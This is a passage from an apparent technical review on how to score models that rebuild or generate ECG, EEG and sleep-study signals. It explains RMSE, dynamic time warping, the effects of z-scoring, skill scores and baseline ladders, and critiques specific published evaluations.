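RMSE and heart-rate error also conflict in their comparison with rival models. On recordings from the hospital dataset BIDMC, CardioFlow had an RMSE of 0.85 and RDDM had 1.32, but CardioFlow's heart rate was off by 6.8 beats a minute and RDDM's by 3.5. Ranking the two by RMSE would therefore favor CardioFlow, even though its heart-rate error was nearly twice as large. A model can get a low RMSE by generating low-amplitude waves, because these add little error when they are in the wrong place.

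Wang and colleagues repeated the main experiment with each window scaled by its minimum and maximum instead of its mean and standard deviation. The RMSE fell from 1.07 to 0.77, while the heart-rate error changed by 0.01 beats a minute. An RMSE on rescaled signals therefore can't be compared between studies that rescale differently. The three example windows they plot have correlations of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.93, far above the average of 0.19, so the plots show good windows rather than typical ones.

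### How dynamic time warping works

Dynamic time warping (DTW) was designed for speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. It pairs each sample of one signal with one or more samples of the other, so that a late peak can be compared with the corresponding peak. Herrmann, Tan and Webb (2023) set out the standard algorithm in *Parameterizing the cost function of Dynamic Time Warping*.

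The computer fills in a table M, called the cost matrix, with one row per reference sample and one column per generated sample. The entry M(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching the first i reference samples with the first j generated ones. The recursion is:

M(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + the smallest of M(i−1, j−1), M(i−1, j) and M(i, j−1)

Each entry M(i, j) is the mismatch between sample i of one signal and sample j of the other, plus the smallest of the three preceding entries, M(i−1, j−1), M(i−1, j) and M(i, j−1). A step from M(i−1, j−1) moves both signals on by one sample. The other two steps move one signal on and hold the other still, which is how the algorithm stretches time. M(0, 0) is set to 0 and all other entries in row 0 and column 0 are infinite, so the matching has to begin with the first sample of both signals. It must also end with the last sample of both, and it can never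 go backwards in time. The DTW distance is the entry in the final corner, M(n, n).

The top left corner of the matrix for the late beat looks like this, with the cheapest path in bold.

| Reference sample | Late: 0 | Late: 0 | Late: 0 | Late: 1.0 | Late: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **0** | 0.64 |
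| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.64 | **0** |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0 |

The two peaks are matched in the third row and fourth column of the table. Both samples are 1.0, so their difference is 0, and the smallest neighbouring entry (up and to the left) is also 0. The path reached this point by matching the second reference sample with two zeros in the late beat, which absorbed the delay. From there, each sample is matched with one of equal value. The last generated zero is matched with both of the reference's last two zeros, and the total distance is 0.

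The shrunken beat gets a different result because DTW can stretch time but not voltage. The 1.0 mV peak has to be matched with a sample no higher than 0.4 mV, so the distance is at least (1.0 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The best path matches the two beats sample for sample and gives a total of 0.45. Stretching can't help the flat line either, since all its samples are the same, and its distance is 0.84. DTW ranks these traces more sensibly than MSE does, with the late beat first and the flat line last.

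DTW also gives the wide beat a distance of 0, because it can match the reference's single peak sample with both samples of the wide QRS complex, even though a complex that doubles in width can point to a conduction block. *Application and development of advanced mathematical tools for population and time series* (2025), a work on pulsars, notes that a DTW distance of zero doesn't mean that two signals are the same. A pause between two waves can also shrink or grow without changing the distance, as long as the voltage stays constant during it.

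The usual safeguard is a warping window, a limit on how far apart in time two matched samples may be. With a window of 0, each sample can be matched only with its counterpart, so DTW becomes the plain sum of squared differences, which is 1.84 for the late beat. A window of one sample brings the distance back to 0. For real ECGs, evaluators should choose the window in milliseconds and make it shorter than the smallest timing error that matters for the diagnosis. A window also reduces computation. A 10-second lead at 500 samples a second needs a matrix of 25 million entries, but a 50-millisecond window reduces that to about 255,000. If the two signals have different lengths, a very narrow window may leave no permitted path, as *Early Abandoning and Pruning for Elastic Distances including Dynamic Time Warping* (2021) points out.

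How to measure the difference between paired points is also a choice. The original algorithm used the absolute difference |xᵢ − yⱼ|, and many programs now use its square. Herrmann and colleagues give an example with one series and two imitations of it. One imitation matches the large waves at the start exactly but flattens the small waves after them, and the other matches only the small waves. With absolute differences, both are at a distance of 9 from the original. With squared differences, the imitation with the correct large waves is much closer, at 9.18 against 16.66. With square roots of the differences, the imitation with the correct small waves is closer, at 6.64 against 8.98.

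For an ECG, squaring the differences gives most of the weight to the QRS complex. The DTW distance of the shrunken beat is 0.45 with squared differences, and the two ST samples contribute 6% of it. With absolute differences, the distance is 1.08 and the ST samples contribute 22%. Neither choice is correct in general, but an evaluator who cares about the ST segment has a reason to prefer absolute differences or, better, to score that segment separately.

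DTW distances also add up over samples, so a longer recording or a higher sampling rate gives a larger number. With squared differences, changing the units from millivolts to microvolts multiplies the distance by a million. *FlowECG* (Bondar, Babenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a distance of 83.96 for its ECG generator and 73.49 for an earlier one. It gives the formula with either squared or absolute differences but doesn't specify which was used, or the window, or the scaling of the signals, so the two values can be compared with each other but not with those from other papers. Both models generate ECGs from diagnostic labels, with no particular patient's heartbeat to reproduce, so the distance can only measure resemblance to real recordings.

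### More than one channel

*Elastic Similarity and Distance Measures for Multivariate Time Series* (Shifaz, Pelletier and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to apply DTW to several channels, independent and dependent. Independent DTW finds the best path for each channel separately and adds up the distances. Dependent DTW uses one path for all channels. Its cost for a pair of samples is the squared difference summed over channels, Σₘ (xᵢ,ₘ − yⱼ,ₘ)², where m numbers the channels, and the recursion is unchanged.

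Suppose both leads of a two-lead ECG equal the reference beat, and a model generates the first lead correctly but the second 100 ms late. Independent DTW warps the second lead back into place and gives a distance of 0. Dependent DTW can't realign one lead without misaligning the other, so it gives 1.84, the same as with no warping. The leads of an ECG record the same heartbeat at the same moment, so a delay between them is an error, and of the two versions only dependent DTW can detect it. For sleep studies, the choice between them is less clear, because the delay between airflow and oxygen saturation varies from patient to patient.

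Bondar and colleagues calculated DTW for each lead and averaged the results, which amounts to the independent version. Brophy, De Vos and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Loss Functions*, used the dependent formula for two-lead ECGs to score their GANs and, in some versions, to penalise them during training. They had normalised the recordings beforehand, so neither the score nor the penalty measured whether the generated waves had the right amplitude in millivolts.

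### What z-scoring does to the scores

DTW detects lost peak height when the signals are in millivolts, but not if the evaluator z-scores each signal first. Z-scoring makes the shrunken beat identical to the reference, as with the two toy heartbeats earlier. MSE, RMSE, PRD and DTW are then all 0 and the correlation is 1, even though the peak has fallen from 1.0 to 0.4 mV and the ST level from 0.20 to 0.08 mV.

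For two z-scored signals, MSE = 2(1 − r), so the squared error adds no information to the correlation, and a paper that reports both a low MSE and a high correlation has reported the same result twice. The late beat, for example, has r = −0.10 and therefore an MSE of 2.20.

When a size error affects only part of the beat, z-scoring makes correct parts look wrong. Suppose a model draws the peak at 0.4 mV and gets everything else right. DTW in millivolts gives 0.36, all of it from the peak. But the lower peak also reduces the standard deviation of the trace from 0.32 to 0.17 mV, and z-scoring divides every sample by that smaller number. The ST segment, which is correct at 0.20 mV, now stands 1.2 standard deviations above the baseline instead of 0.6. DTW on the z-scored traces is no longer 0, but anyone looking for the cause would find a raised ST segment that the model never produced.

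Converting the output back to millivolts before scoring fixes this. If a study must use scaled signals, it should divide both signals by the same number, such as the reference's standard deviation, which changes the units without hiding a difference in size. In the shrunken example, this gives an MSE of 0.53 instead of 0. Removing size is appropriate when a comparison isn't meant to measure it, but that isn't the case for a patient's ECG. *Quantifying the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Engineered Cardiac Microbundles* (2026), for example, normalises measurements of lab-grown heart tissue before DTW to compare the variety of waveforms within each tissue, not the strength of one tissue against another.

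| Score | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| MSE and RMSE, in mV | Which wave the error is in, and whether the cause is timing or size |
| PRD | The same, and the error's size in mV; a baseline offset can make it look small |
| Pearson correlation | Overall size and offset |
| DTW, in mV | Delays within the warping window, and the duration of waves and pauses |
| Independent DTW on several channels | The same, and delays between channels |
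| Any of these, after z-scoring each signal by itself | Overall size and offset, as well as whatever the score ignores in mV |

Some teams use several scores at once for this reason. *Event-based sampled ECG morphology reconstruction through self-similarity* (2022) combines PRD, DTW and a count of correctly placed P and T waves, because a constant signal and a slightly skewed but otherwise correct heartbeat can have the same PRD. *The Stationarity Bias* (2026), on filling gaps in glucose readings, adds DTW to RMSE to capture the shape of the curve. The translation study *Beyond Single-Channel* (2025) reports RMSE and PRD together with the error in the height difference between the R and T waves. In the shrunken beat, that difference falls from 0.6 to 0.24 mV, an error of 60%, although the correlation is still 1.

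### Measuring timing on its own

Another approach is to measure size, speed and timing separately. This is hard with real recordings because nobody knows the exact rhythm underneath the noise. Haque, Elhabian and Pettine (2026) therefore built artificial signals with known properties in *Timesynth*. They fitted formulas made of slowly varying sine waves to real ECG, EEG and pulse-wave recordings, then drew new signals from the fitted ranges. They trained 11 forecasting models on these signals to predict the next 10 seconds from the previous 5.

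To measure timing, they calculated each signal's phase at every moment, meaning how many degrees it is through its cycle, and averaged the difference between the two signals. They left out moments when the true signal was too weak for its phase to mean much. They then compared models with similar mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error without squaring. Among these, simple linear models were more than 50 degrees out of phase, while models that process the signal in short pieces stayed under 10. The gap between the best and worst model families was 28 degrees on the simplest signals and 53 on the most complex. At 1.2 heartbeats a second, a full cycle takes 833 milliseconds, so 53 degrees is about 123 milliseconds.

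Haque and colleagues overstate their result when they describe such errors as invisible to standard metrics. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between MAE and phase error was 0.93, 0.90 and 0.97 on the three types of signal, so sorting the models by MAE would have put them in nearly the same order as sorting them by timing. "Similar" error also covered the middle 60% of the range. For a sine wave of the correct height, the MAE at a lag of 53 degrees is about five times the MAE at 10 degrees, so two models that differed only in this way would not have had similar errors. The study does show that MAE is a rough guide to timing and can't be used to identify which kind of mistake a model makes.

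The study's measures also don't fully separate amplitude from timing. It uses MAE to measure amplitude, but MAE also rises when the timing is wrong. In the eight-sample example, the late beat has an MAE of 0.30 mV and the shrunken beat 0.135 mV, so the trace with the correct wave heights has more than twice the "amplitude error" of the trace with waves at 40% of their correct height. The phase error doesn't depend on size, so an oscillation at 40% of its height has the same phase as the original.

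The artificial signals are also much smoother than an ECG. Haque and colleagues left the R peaks out of the recordings they fitted, because sine waves can't represent them, and sampled the signals only 10 times a second. At that rate, a QRS complex would be a single sample, and a delay of 123 milliseconds is little more than one step. All the tests were single-channel forecasts, in which timing errors can build up as the prediction continues. A model that fills a gap has the real signal on both sides, so it should drift less, but the study did not test this.

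## Comparing the model with trivial baselines

None of these scores has a natural pass mark, because the same error can be impressive on a hard task and poor on an easy one. *CAFE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same three networks and training scheme to rebuild missing channels in several kinds of recording. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which is the squared error divided by the power of the real signal, was 0.016 to 0.024 on one EEG dataset and 0.41 to 0.47 on an ECG dataset. The EEG came from a dense array of electrodes, so a missing channel often had a recorded neighbour close by, whereas on the ECGs the networks had to work from three leads or only one.

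A trivial baseline is a prediction that needs little or no learning, such as a flat line at the signal's average. It shows how hard the task is. If the baseline does as well as the model, the model's low error comes from the task being easy.

### The skill score

The skill score puts the two errors into one number:

Skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(baseline)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the eight-sample heartbeat used earlier, the flat-line baseline has an MSE of 0.104 mV², which gives the shrunken beat a skill score of 0.47, the wide beat −0.20 and the late beat −1.20. When the baseline is the signal's own average, its MSE equals the signal's variance, so the skill score is the share of the variance that the model explains.

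Because the skill score is based on squared errors, a high score can make the error in millivolts seem smaller than it is. A skill of 0.75 only halves the RMSE, so if the baseline is typically wrong by 0.2 mV, the model is still wrong by 0.1 mV, which is the size of an abnormal ST shift. The skill score also has every weakness of MSE, which, for example, tends to penalize a short delay more than a missing beat.

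The skill score also depends on whether the evaluator pools the errors or averages the scores from separate stretches of signal. For example, a test might have two equally long stretches, one restless and one quiet. On the restless stretch, the baseline's MSE is 1 and the model's is 0.1. On the quiet one, the baseline's is 0.01 and the model's is 0.02. The skill on the pooled errors is 0.88, but the separate scores are 0.9 and −1, which average to slightly below zero. The pooled score hides the fact that the model did worse than a flat line on the quiet stretch.

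### A ladder of baselines

The baselines below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The errors are for a signal with a variance of 1, so a flat line at the average has an expected MSE of 1.

| Baseline | What it uses | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | The signal's mean | 1 |
| Last value carried forward | The last sample before the gap | 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between that sample and the missing one |
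| Straight line | The samples on both sides of the gap | Near 0 for a short gap in a slow signal, about 1.67 for a long gap |
| Average beat | The patient's intact beats and an estimate of the rhythm | Depends mostly on timing |
| Copy of a nearby channel | A channel that kept recording | 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two channels |
| Linear regression on other channels | The same, plus intact data for fitting the weights | 1 − r² with one channel, lower with several |
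| Exact formula | Channels that determine the missing one | 0 |

Which baseline is best depends on the signal and the length of the gap. Carrying the last value forward works well for oxygen saturation over a few seconds, and a straight line can be hard to beat in slow signals such as glucose readings. In a long gap, the values at the edges don't help predict the middle, so ρ falls to zero and carrying the last value forward has twice the error of the flat line. An evaluator should therefore calculate several baselines and compare the model with the best one.

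A simple baseline for filling a gap in an ECG is to use the patient's average heartbeat. The evaluator aligns the intact beats on their R peaks, averages them, and repeats the result through the gap at the patient's recent heart rate. The waves then have roughly the right amplitude because they come from the same patient, but the timing drifts. If the beats are 800 milliseconds apart and the estimate is 1% too long, the tenth beat arrives 80 milliseconds late, far enough to move a narrow QRS complex off its true position. If a finger sensor kept working during the gap, its pulses can be used to time the beats. An average beat placed a fixed time before each pulse also gives a baseline for translating a pulse wave into an ECG. It would get the heart rate right without any information about the patient's ST segment.

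A copy of a nearby channel has the wrong amplitude if that channel's waves are larger or smaller than the missing channel's. Linear regression corrects this by predicting the missing channel as a weighted sum of the available channels, with the weights chosen to minimise the squared error on separate data. It is the most useful baseline for a missing channel because it takes seconds to fit and can use the same inputs as the model.

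Some channels can be calculated exactly from others. For example, leads I and II determine the other four limb leads. A baseline that uses the exact formula has zero error, so no model can beat it. The developer should calculate those channels and leave them out of the score.

### A low error with only the weakest baseline

The flat line is often a paper's only baseline. *PedSleepMAE* (Pandey, Saeed and Lee, 2024) trained a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden pieces of its input, on 2,379 sleep studies of children. Each study had 16 channels: seven of EEG, two of eye movement, chin muscle activity, carbon dioxide, oxygen saturation, chest and abdominal effort, snoring, and airflow from a breathing machine. The pieces hidden during training were only 8 samples long, or about 0.06 seconds.

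In a much harder test, Pandey and colleagues removed one whole channel at a time and had the model rebuild 30 seconds of it from the other 15. Across 5,000 such segments, the average MSE ranged from 0.0009 for snoring to 0.082 for oxygen saturation and chest effort. Because they had z-scored every channel, they compared these errors with the MSE of 1 expected from filling in the average. Against that baseline, the skill scores are between 0.92 and 0.999.

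A stronger baseline could greatly change how well the model appears to perform. The model had an MSE of 0.0199 on the EEG channel C3-M2, which measures the voltage between an electrode over the left side of the head and one behind the right ear. Regression on a single neighbouring channel has an expected MSE of 1 − r², so a neighbour correlated at 0.99 would give the same MSE. The table shows how the model's skill on this channel would depend on its correlation with its best neighbour.

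| Correlation with the best neighbour | MSE of regression on it | Skill of a model with MSE 0.0199 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

Pandey and colleagues don't report the correlations between channels, so we don't know which row applies. High correlations are plausible, because three other channels in the set (F3-M2, O1-M2 and one of the eye channels) use the same electrode behind the right ear, and anything that disturbs that electrode appears in all four. Regression on all 15 remaining channels would have settled the question without new data.

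A second problem is that the paper doesn't state whether the team scaled each 30-second segment, each night or the whole collection. If it scaled each segment separately, a flat line has an MSE of exactly 1 in every segment. If it scaled longer recordings, a flat line has an MSE of 1 only on average. For example, if the child is restless for 2% of the night and the signal's standard deviation is then 20 times as large, the variance in the quiet 98% is only 0.11. A flat line therefore has an MSE of 0.11 in the quiet segments, although it contains no brain waves.

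The spread of the errors suggests that something like this happened. For C3-M2, the standard deviation of the error was 0.187, more than nine times the mean. Both numbers would result if 56 segments had an MSE of about 1.8 and the other 4,944 had no error. The real errors were surely more varied, but a few segments probably account for most of the total. In all 16 channels, the standard deviation was between 4 and 11 times the mean, and Pandey and colleagues write that this makes a definite statement difficult. The average error therefore describes neither a typical segment nor a bad one. The median error and a skill score for each segment would describe both.

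It is also unclear what the errors mean in clinical units. The MSE of 0.082 for oxygen saturation corresponds to an RMSE of 0.29 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 1 percentage point, the error would be a negligible 0.3 points. But if a loose finger sensor read 0 for 1% of the time, the standard deviation would rise to almost 10 points, and the same MSE would mean an error of 2.8 points, nearly as large as the 3-point drop that counts towards a hypopnoea.

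Pandey and colleagues also report DTW distances, but they give no baseline and don't describe how they calculated the distances for this test. For the snoring channel, the MSE of 0.000876 over 3,840 samples is a summed squared error of about 3.4. DTW with squared differences can't exceed that sum, because pairing the samples one to one is always a permitted path. The reported distance is 49.5, so if both scores come from the same segments, the team can't have summed squared differences. Summed absolute differences would fit. A flat line would then have a distance of around 3,000 on a typical segment scaled by itself, and far less on a quiet segment scaled over the whole night. The 49.5 is therefore as hard to judge as the MSE.

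Pandey and colleagues show a reconstructed segment of one EEG channel, F3-M2, beside the original and remark that the amplitudes differ but the shape is similar. The amplitude difference could matter a great deal for sleep staging, because slow waves are scored using a 75 µV amplitude threshold.

### Linear filters and exact formulas for missing ECG leads

Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026) used a much better test design in *BiMa-ECGSR*. Their network rebuilds a 12-lead ECG from one to four recorded leads. They chose six input sets, including lead I, which a smartwatch records, lead II, which many bedside monitors show, and leads I, II and V1, which a common five-electrode hospital monitor provides. They trained on 17,417 ECGs from PTB-XL and tested on 2,198 others from the same collection, then on 10,275 from Georgia in the US and 43,559 from China. They did not use the Georgia or China data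 for training or for choosing the final model.

They compared the network with two baselines from the top of the ladder. The first is a linear filter, a form of regression that estimates each missing lead at each moment as a weighted sum of the recorded leads' samples from 100 milliseconds before to 100 milliseconds after. With one input lead, the filter has 101 weights for each missing lead, while the network has about 2.7 million in total. The second baseline, which applies whenever leads I and II are available, calculates the other four limb leads exactly and uses the linear filter only for the chest leads.

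The table gives the median Pearson correlation with the real chest leads in the PTB-XL test, and the percentage by which the network reduced the filter's mean absolute error.

| Recorded leads | Linear filter | Network | Margin | Reduction in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.783 | 0.919 | 0.136 | 33% |
| II | 0.785 | 0.917 | 0.132 | 32% |
| I, II | 0.849 | 0.939 | 0.090 | 32% |
| I, II, V1 | 0.930 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 28% |
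| I, II, V2 | 0.950 | 0.971 | 0.021 | 22% |
| I, II, V1, V4 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.016 | 22% |

The network beat the filter with all six input sets and in all three collections, by 0.012 to 0.136. Its margin shrank from 0.136 to 0.016 as recorded chest leads were added. Without the filter for comparison, readers could give machine learning too much credit for the network's score of 0.979 from four leads, because the filter gets most of that score with a few hundred weights per lead.

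The correlation margin exaggerates the decline, because scores close to 1 have little room left to differ. The network's advantage in absolute error falls less, from a third to about a fifth. Lomoio and colleagues still call the filter a strong alternative when four leads are available. It is also much faster, rebuilding a 10-second ECG from lead II in about 1 millisecond on one processor thread, while the network takes 1.3 seconds on two.

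The network improves on the filter most when the input lead records the heart from an unhelpful angle. With lead I as the only input, the filter's correlation with lead aVF was 0.390 and the network's was 0.713. For chest lead V2, the correlations were 0.557 and 0.892. Part of this advantage depends on the new patients resembling those in the training data. When the team moved from the PTB-XL dataset to the Georgia dataset with lead I as the input, the network's correlation on the chest leads fell by 0.070 and the filter's by 0.043, although the network stayed ahead.

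#### How derivable leads inflate the average

The table covers only chest leads because including the limb leads would inflate the baseline's median correlation. With leads I, II, V1 and V4 recorded, eight leads are missing, and four of them are limb leads that the formulas give exactly. If the evaluator pools all eight, half of the baseline's correlations are practically 1. The median then falls between the perfect scores and the best chest-lead scores, at 0.999, even though the median for the chest leads alone is 0.962.

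The network learned the limb-lead relations only approximately from examples, so its pooled score was 0.995. Pooling therefore ranks the baseline above the network, even though the network does better on the leads that need a model. Pooling also inflates both methods' scores. From leads I and II, the network's median is 0.980 over all ten missing leads and 0.939 over the chest leads. Four of the ten can be calculated exactly from leads I and II, so a study that reports only the first figure overstates how well the network reconstructs the other six.

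#### Regression against diffusion

Lomoio and colleagues also trained a diffusion model with almost the same network. From lead II, its median correlation over the 11 missing leads was 0.903 when it generated the ECG in one step and 0.862 in six, compared with 0.914 for the plain network and 0.784 for the filter. A single step estimates the average of all the ECGs that could fit the input, which tends to improve sample-by-sample scores. Six steps produce one possible ECG, with details that may be wrong for this patient. The six-step ECG could still be more useful to a cardiologist, because averaging can shrink the waves.

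#### The classifier test

To test whether software could still read the rebuilt ECGs, the team trained a classifier on real 12-lead ECGs from PTB-XL and applied it unchanged to the rebuilt ones. It sorted them into five broad groups: normal, heart attack, ST or T wave change, conduction disturbance and thickened heart muscle. The team scored it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random ECG with a condition above a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

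The classifier scored 0.912 on real ECGs. On ECGs rebuilt from lead II, it scored 0.843 with the network and 0.787 with the linear filter. With leads I, II, V1 and V4 recorded, it scored 0.908 with the network and 0.902 with the filter, which is only 0.010 below the score on real ECGs. Across all three collections, the network beat the filter by 0.001 to 0.016 when three or four leads were recorded. The score for heart attacks depended most on having a chest lead. It was 0.823 from lead II and 0.914 once V1 was available, close to the 0.924 on real ECGs.

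Some of the similarity comes from the leads the model didn't have to rebuild, because the team put the recorded leads back before running the classifier. Lomoio and colleagues also point out that a rebuilt lead is calculated from the recorded ones, so it can't add diagnostic information. The good scores mean existing 12-lead software can use these ECGs.

#### What the comparison left out

Lomoio and colleagues state that the comparison covers the shape of the leads but not their size. They z-scored every lead in every five-second window, so they did not assess amplitudes in millivolts, ratios between leads, or voltage criteria such as those for a thickened left ventricle. The classifier also received z-scored leads, which makes thickened heart muscle harder to recognise even in real ECGs. The group with thickened heart muscle had the lowest score on real ECGs, at 0.842.

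They add that they stored each lead's mean and standard deviation, which would allow a later evaluation in millivolts. But these numbers come from the real leads, which a patient with only a smartwatch doesn't have, so using them to rescale the network's output would give it part of the answer before scoring. In a fair test, the model would predict the size of each missing lead's signal from the recorded leads, as a linear regression fitted in millivolts does automatically.

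### The choice of recorded leads

A baseline's score depends heavily on which leads go into it. In *Lead Selection Protocols for the Reconstruction of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram*, Obianom, Abdullahi and colleagues used plain linear regression to rebuild nine leads from three in 1,000 normal ECGs. When they changed only the three input leads, the average correlation ranged from 0.74 with leads II, V4 and V5 to 0.93 with leads III, aVR and V3, and the RMSE from 0.16 to 0.10 mV.

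Part of this gap arises because leads III and aVR together determine all six limb leads. Four of the nine rebuilt leads can therefore be calculated almost exactly, whereas the other input sets contain only one limb lead, which is not enough to calculate any of the others. If those four leads have a correlation of 1, an average of 0.93 over nine leads implies about 0.87 for the five chest leads. The set is still a sensible choice for a device, but the 0.93 overstates how well regression estimates the chest leads.

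Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) made the most complete comparison of input leads in *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction*. Using PTB-XL, they fitted a linear regression, a ridge regression (which keeps the weights small) and a small convolutional network to each of the 4,094 possible sets of one to 11 leads. They also trained a Transformer, a more elaborate network, on 32 of the sets. To evaluate the reconstructions, they used a classifier trained on real ECGs and measured its F1 score, averaged over the same five diagnostic groups. The classifier scored 0.675 on real 12-lead ECGs.

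| Recorded leads | Linear regression: correlation | Networks: correlation | Linear regression: F1 | Networks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.765 and 0.783 | 0.526 | 0.533 and 0.558 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.900 and 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.654 and 0.655 |
| 6 | 0.912 | 0.950 and 0.948 | 0.680 | 0.677 and 0.676 |

With the best single lead, the networks were far ahead on correlation but at most 0.032 ahead on F1. With the best sets of six or more leads, all four methods were within 0.005 of each other on F1. Linear regression even had a slightly higher F1 than real ECGs, which suggests that the classifier can't detect small differences in waveform.

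When given only one lead, the regression achieves a weak correlation because Zhang and colleagues fitted it moment by moment, so it can only produce scaled copies of that lead. The filter that Lomoio and colleagues used also draws on neighbouring moments, and it reached a correlation of about 0.78 from one lead. The two figures come from different averages and sampling rates, but they suggest that a slightly better baseline would have closed much of the gap.

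Zhang and colleagues also found that the leads with the best correlation did not give the best diagnoses. On a collection of Chinese ECGs, regression from leads III, aVR, V2 and V4 had an average correlation of 0.889 and an F1 of 0.691. Regression from leads II, V1, V2 and V5 had a correlation of only 0.770 but an F1 of 0.706. They take this as evidence that correlation is not an adequate substitute for diagnostic value.

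That conclusion is right in general, but this example supports it less than it seems to. Leads III and aVR again determine the other limb leads, so four of the eight missing leads in the first set have a correlation of nearly 1. The other four, all chest leads, must average about 0.78, almost the same as the second set's 0.77. The first set also had a slightly better F1 on PTB-XL, 0.671 against 0.667.

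Whether a neural network beats regression also depends on the amount of training data. In *The Potential of Wave Masking in 12-Lead Electrocardiogram Reconstruction*, Obianom, Ng and Li rebuilt five chest leads from leads I, II and V3 in 80 patients, half of whom had had a heart attack. They gave the regression three extra inputs, which contained only the P wave, the QRS complex or the T wave and were zero elsewhere. The regression had an average correlation of 0.924, against 0.906 and 0.922 for two neural networks, and an RMSE of 0.079 mV, against 0.086 and 0.081. The differences weren't statistically significant. With 64 patients in each round of training, the networks had little chance to learn nonlinear relationships, so the result doesn't conflict with the steady advantage that Lomoio and colleagues found for networks after training on 17,417 ECGs.

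### Interpolation for missing EEG electrodes

For a missing EEG channel, the usual baseline is interpolation from the other electrodes. The simplest method averages a few neighbours. The standard one, spherical-spline interpolation, treats the head as a sphere, fits a smooth surface through the recorded voltages at each moment, and uses it to estimate the voltage at the missing position. The estimate is a weighted sum of the other channels, as in linear regression, but the weights come from the electrode positions and need no training data. *Assigning channel weights using an attention mechanism* describes an earlier comparison in which methods that use all the electrodes, including the spherical spline, did better than averaging the nearest few.

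Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026) call the spline a "surprisingly strong baseline" in *ZUNA*. The skull blurs the brain's electrical activity, so nearby electrodes record much the same signal and a smooth surface estimates a missing channel well. The estimate gets poor when there are few electrodes, because the surface has to span long distances. *HAPPILEE*, a software pipeline for EEGs with few electrodes, comes with a warning against analysing interpolated channels when the electrodes are far apart, because their signal comes from distant parts of the scalp.

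The company Zyphra trained ZUNA, a diffusion model with 380 million parameters, on about 2 million channel-hours of EEG. Its successor was trained on 3.5 million. In *ZUNA1.1*, Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026) tested the successor by deleting random channels from four datasets and comparing the rebuilt channels with the real ones. The table shows its normalised error and the skill scores calculated from it. The last column assumes the usual normalisation by signal power, which gives a flat line at zero an error of 1.

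| Dataset | Channels deleted | ZUNA1.1 | Spline | Skill against spline | Skill against flat line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANPHY-Sleep | 20% | 0.342 | 0.328 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| ANPHY-Sleep | 90% | 0.745 | 1.443 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| BCI2000 | 20% | 0.367 | 0.385 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| BCI2000 | 90% | 0.711 | 1.715 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| BerlinBCI | 20% | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| BerlinBCI | 90% | 1.486 | 2.718 | 0.45 | −0.49 |
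| AAD | 20% | 0.890 | 0.970 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| AAD | 90% | 0.836 | 1.608 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The paper's summary that the model substantially outperforms the spline holds when many channels are missing. With 20% of the channels missing, which is closer to the usual case of a few bad electrodes, the two are nearly equal on ANPHY-Sleep and BCI2000, and the spline is marginally ahead on ANPHY-Sleep. In the evaluation of the first ZUNA model, the team used only the first 30 minutes of each night from ANPHY-Sleep, when the participants were still awake, so the dataset contributed none of the large slow waves of deep sleep.

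The 90% rows show how a weak baseline can make a model look good. On BerlinBCI the model's error is little more than half the spline's, a skill of 0.45, but both errors are above 1, so a flat line would have been more accurate than either. Comparing the model with the flat line, the better of the two baselines here, would have revealed a failure instead of the clear win in the published comparison.

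Which channels are deleted also matters. When Warner and colleagues removed all the electrodes in one region of the scalp, the spline could no longer use the nearest electrodes and usually did much worse than the model. For the left frontal region in BerlinBCI, the spline's error was 1.709 and the model's was 0.625. Over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, the spline was still slightly better in two of the four datasets.

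Even the spline's score varies between studies. *Coordinate-Queryable Neural Field Reconstruction for EEG Spatial Super-Resolution with Unseen-Electrode Generation* (2026) reports normalised spline errors of 0.39 to 0.69 on a dataset labelled AAD, rising as fewer channels remained. In the ZUNA1.1 results, the spline's errors on a dataset with the same label run from 0.90 to 1.61. The ranges don't overlap, although the spline is a fixed formula with nothing to train. The two teams may not have used the same recordings or deleted the same share of channels. Warner and colleagues warn that such values can't be compared across studies because they depend so much on filtering, electrode layout and test procedure. A new model therefore has to be compared with a spline run on the same data, not with a score copied from another paper.

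Neither ZUNA evaluation included a regression fitted to the same person's earlier recording. If an electrode fails at three in the morning, the hours recorded before the failure show how its signal related to those of the other electrodes, including its size in microvolts. A regression could learn that relationship in seconds, and it would be a harder baseline to beat than a spline, whose weights depend only on electrode positions.

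## Choosing the recordings and gaps to test on

The choice of test data can change the result of a comparison, as can a stronger baseline. The evaluator decides which patients and hospitals the recordings come from, which parts of them to hide, and whether to report one average or several.

### New patients and new hospitals

Developers usually cut recordings into windows, train on most of them and test on the rest. If they assign the windows at random, the same patients end up in both groups, and a model can score well by learning the peculiarities of those patients. Overlapping windows make this worse. *The Stationarity Bias* concerns continuous glucose monitors, which take a reading every five minutes. Its training windows are 288 readings (24 hours) long and start 57 readings apart, so neighbouring windows share 80% of their readings. If the team had put a random 70% of such windows in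 the training set, about 91% of the remaining windows would have had a direct neighbour in that set. The team instead split the data by patient, with 70% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing.

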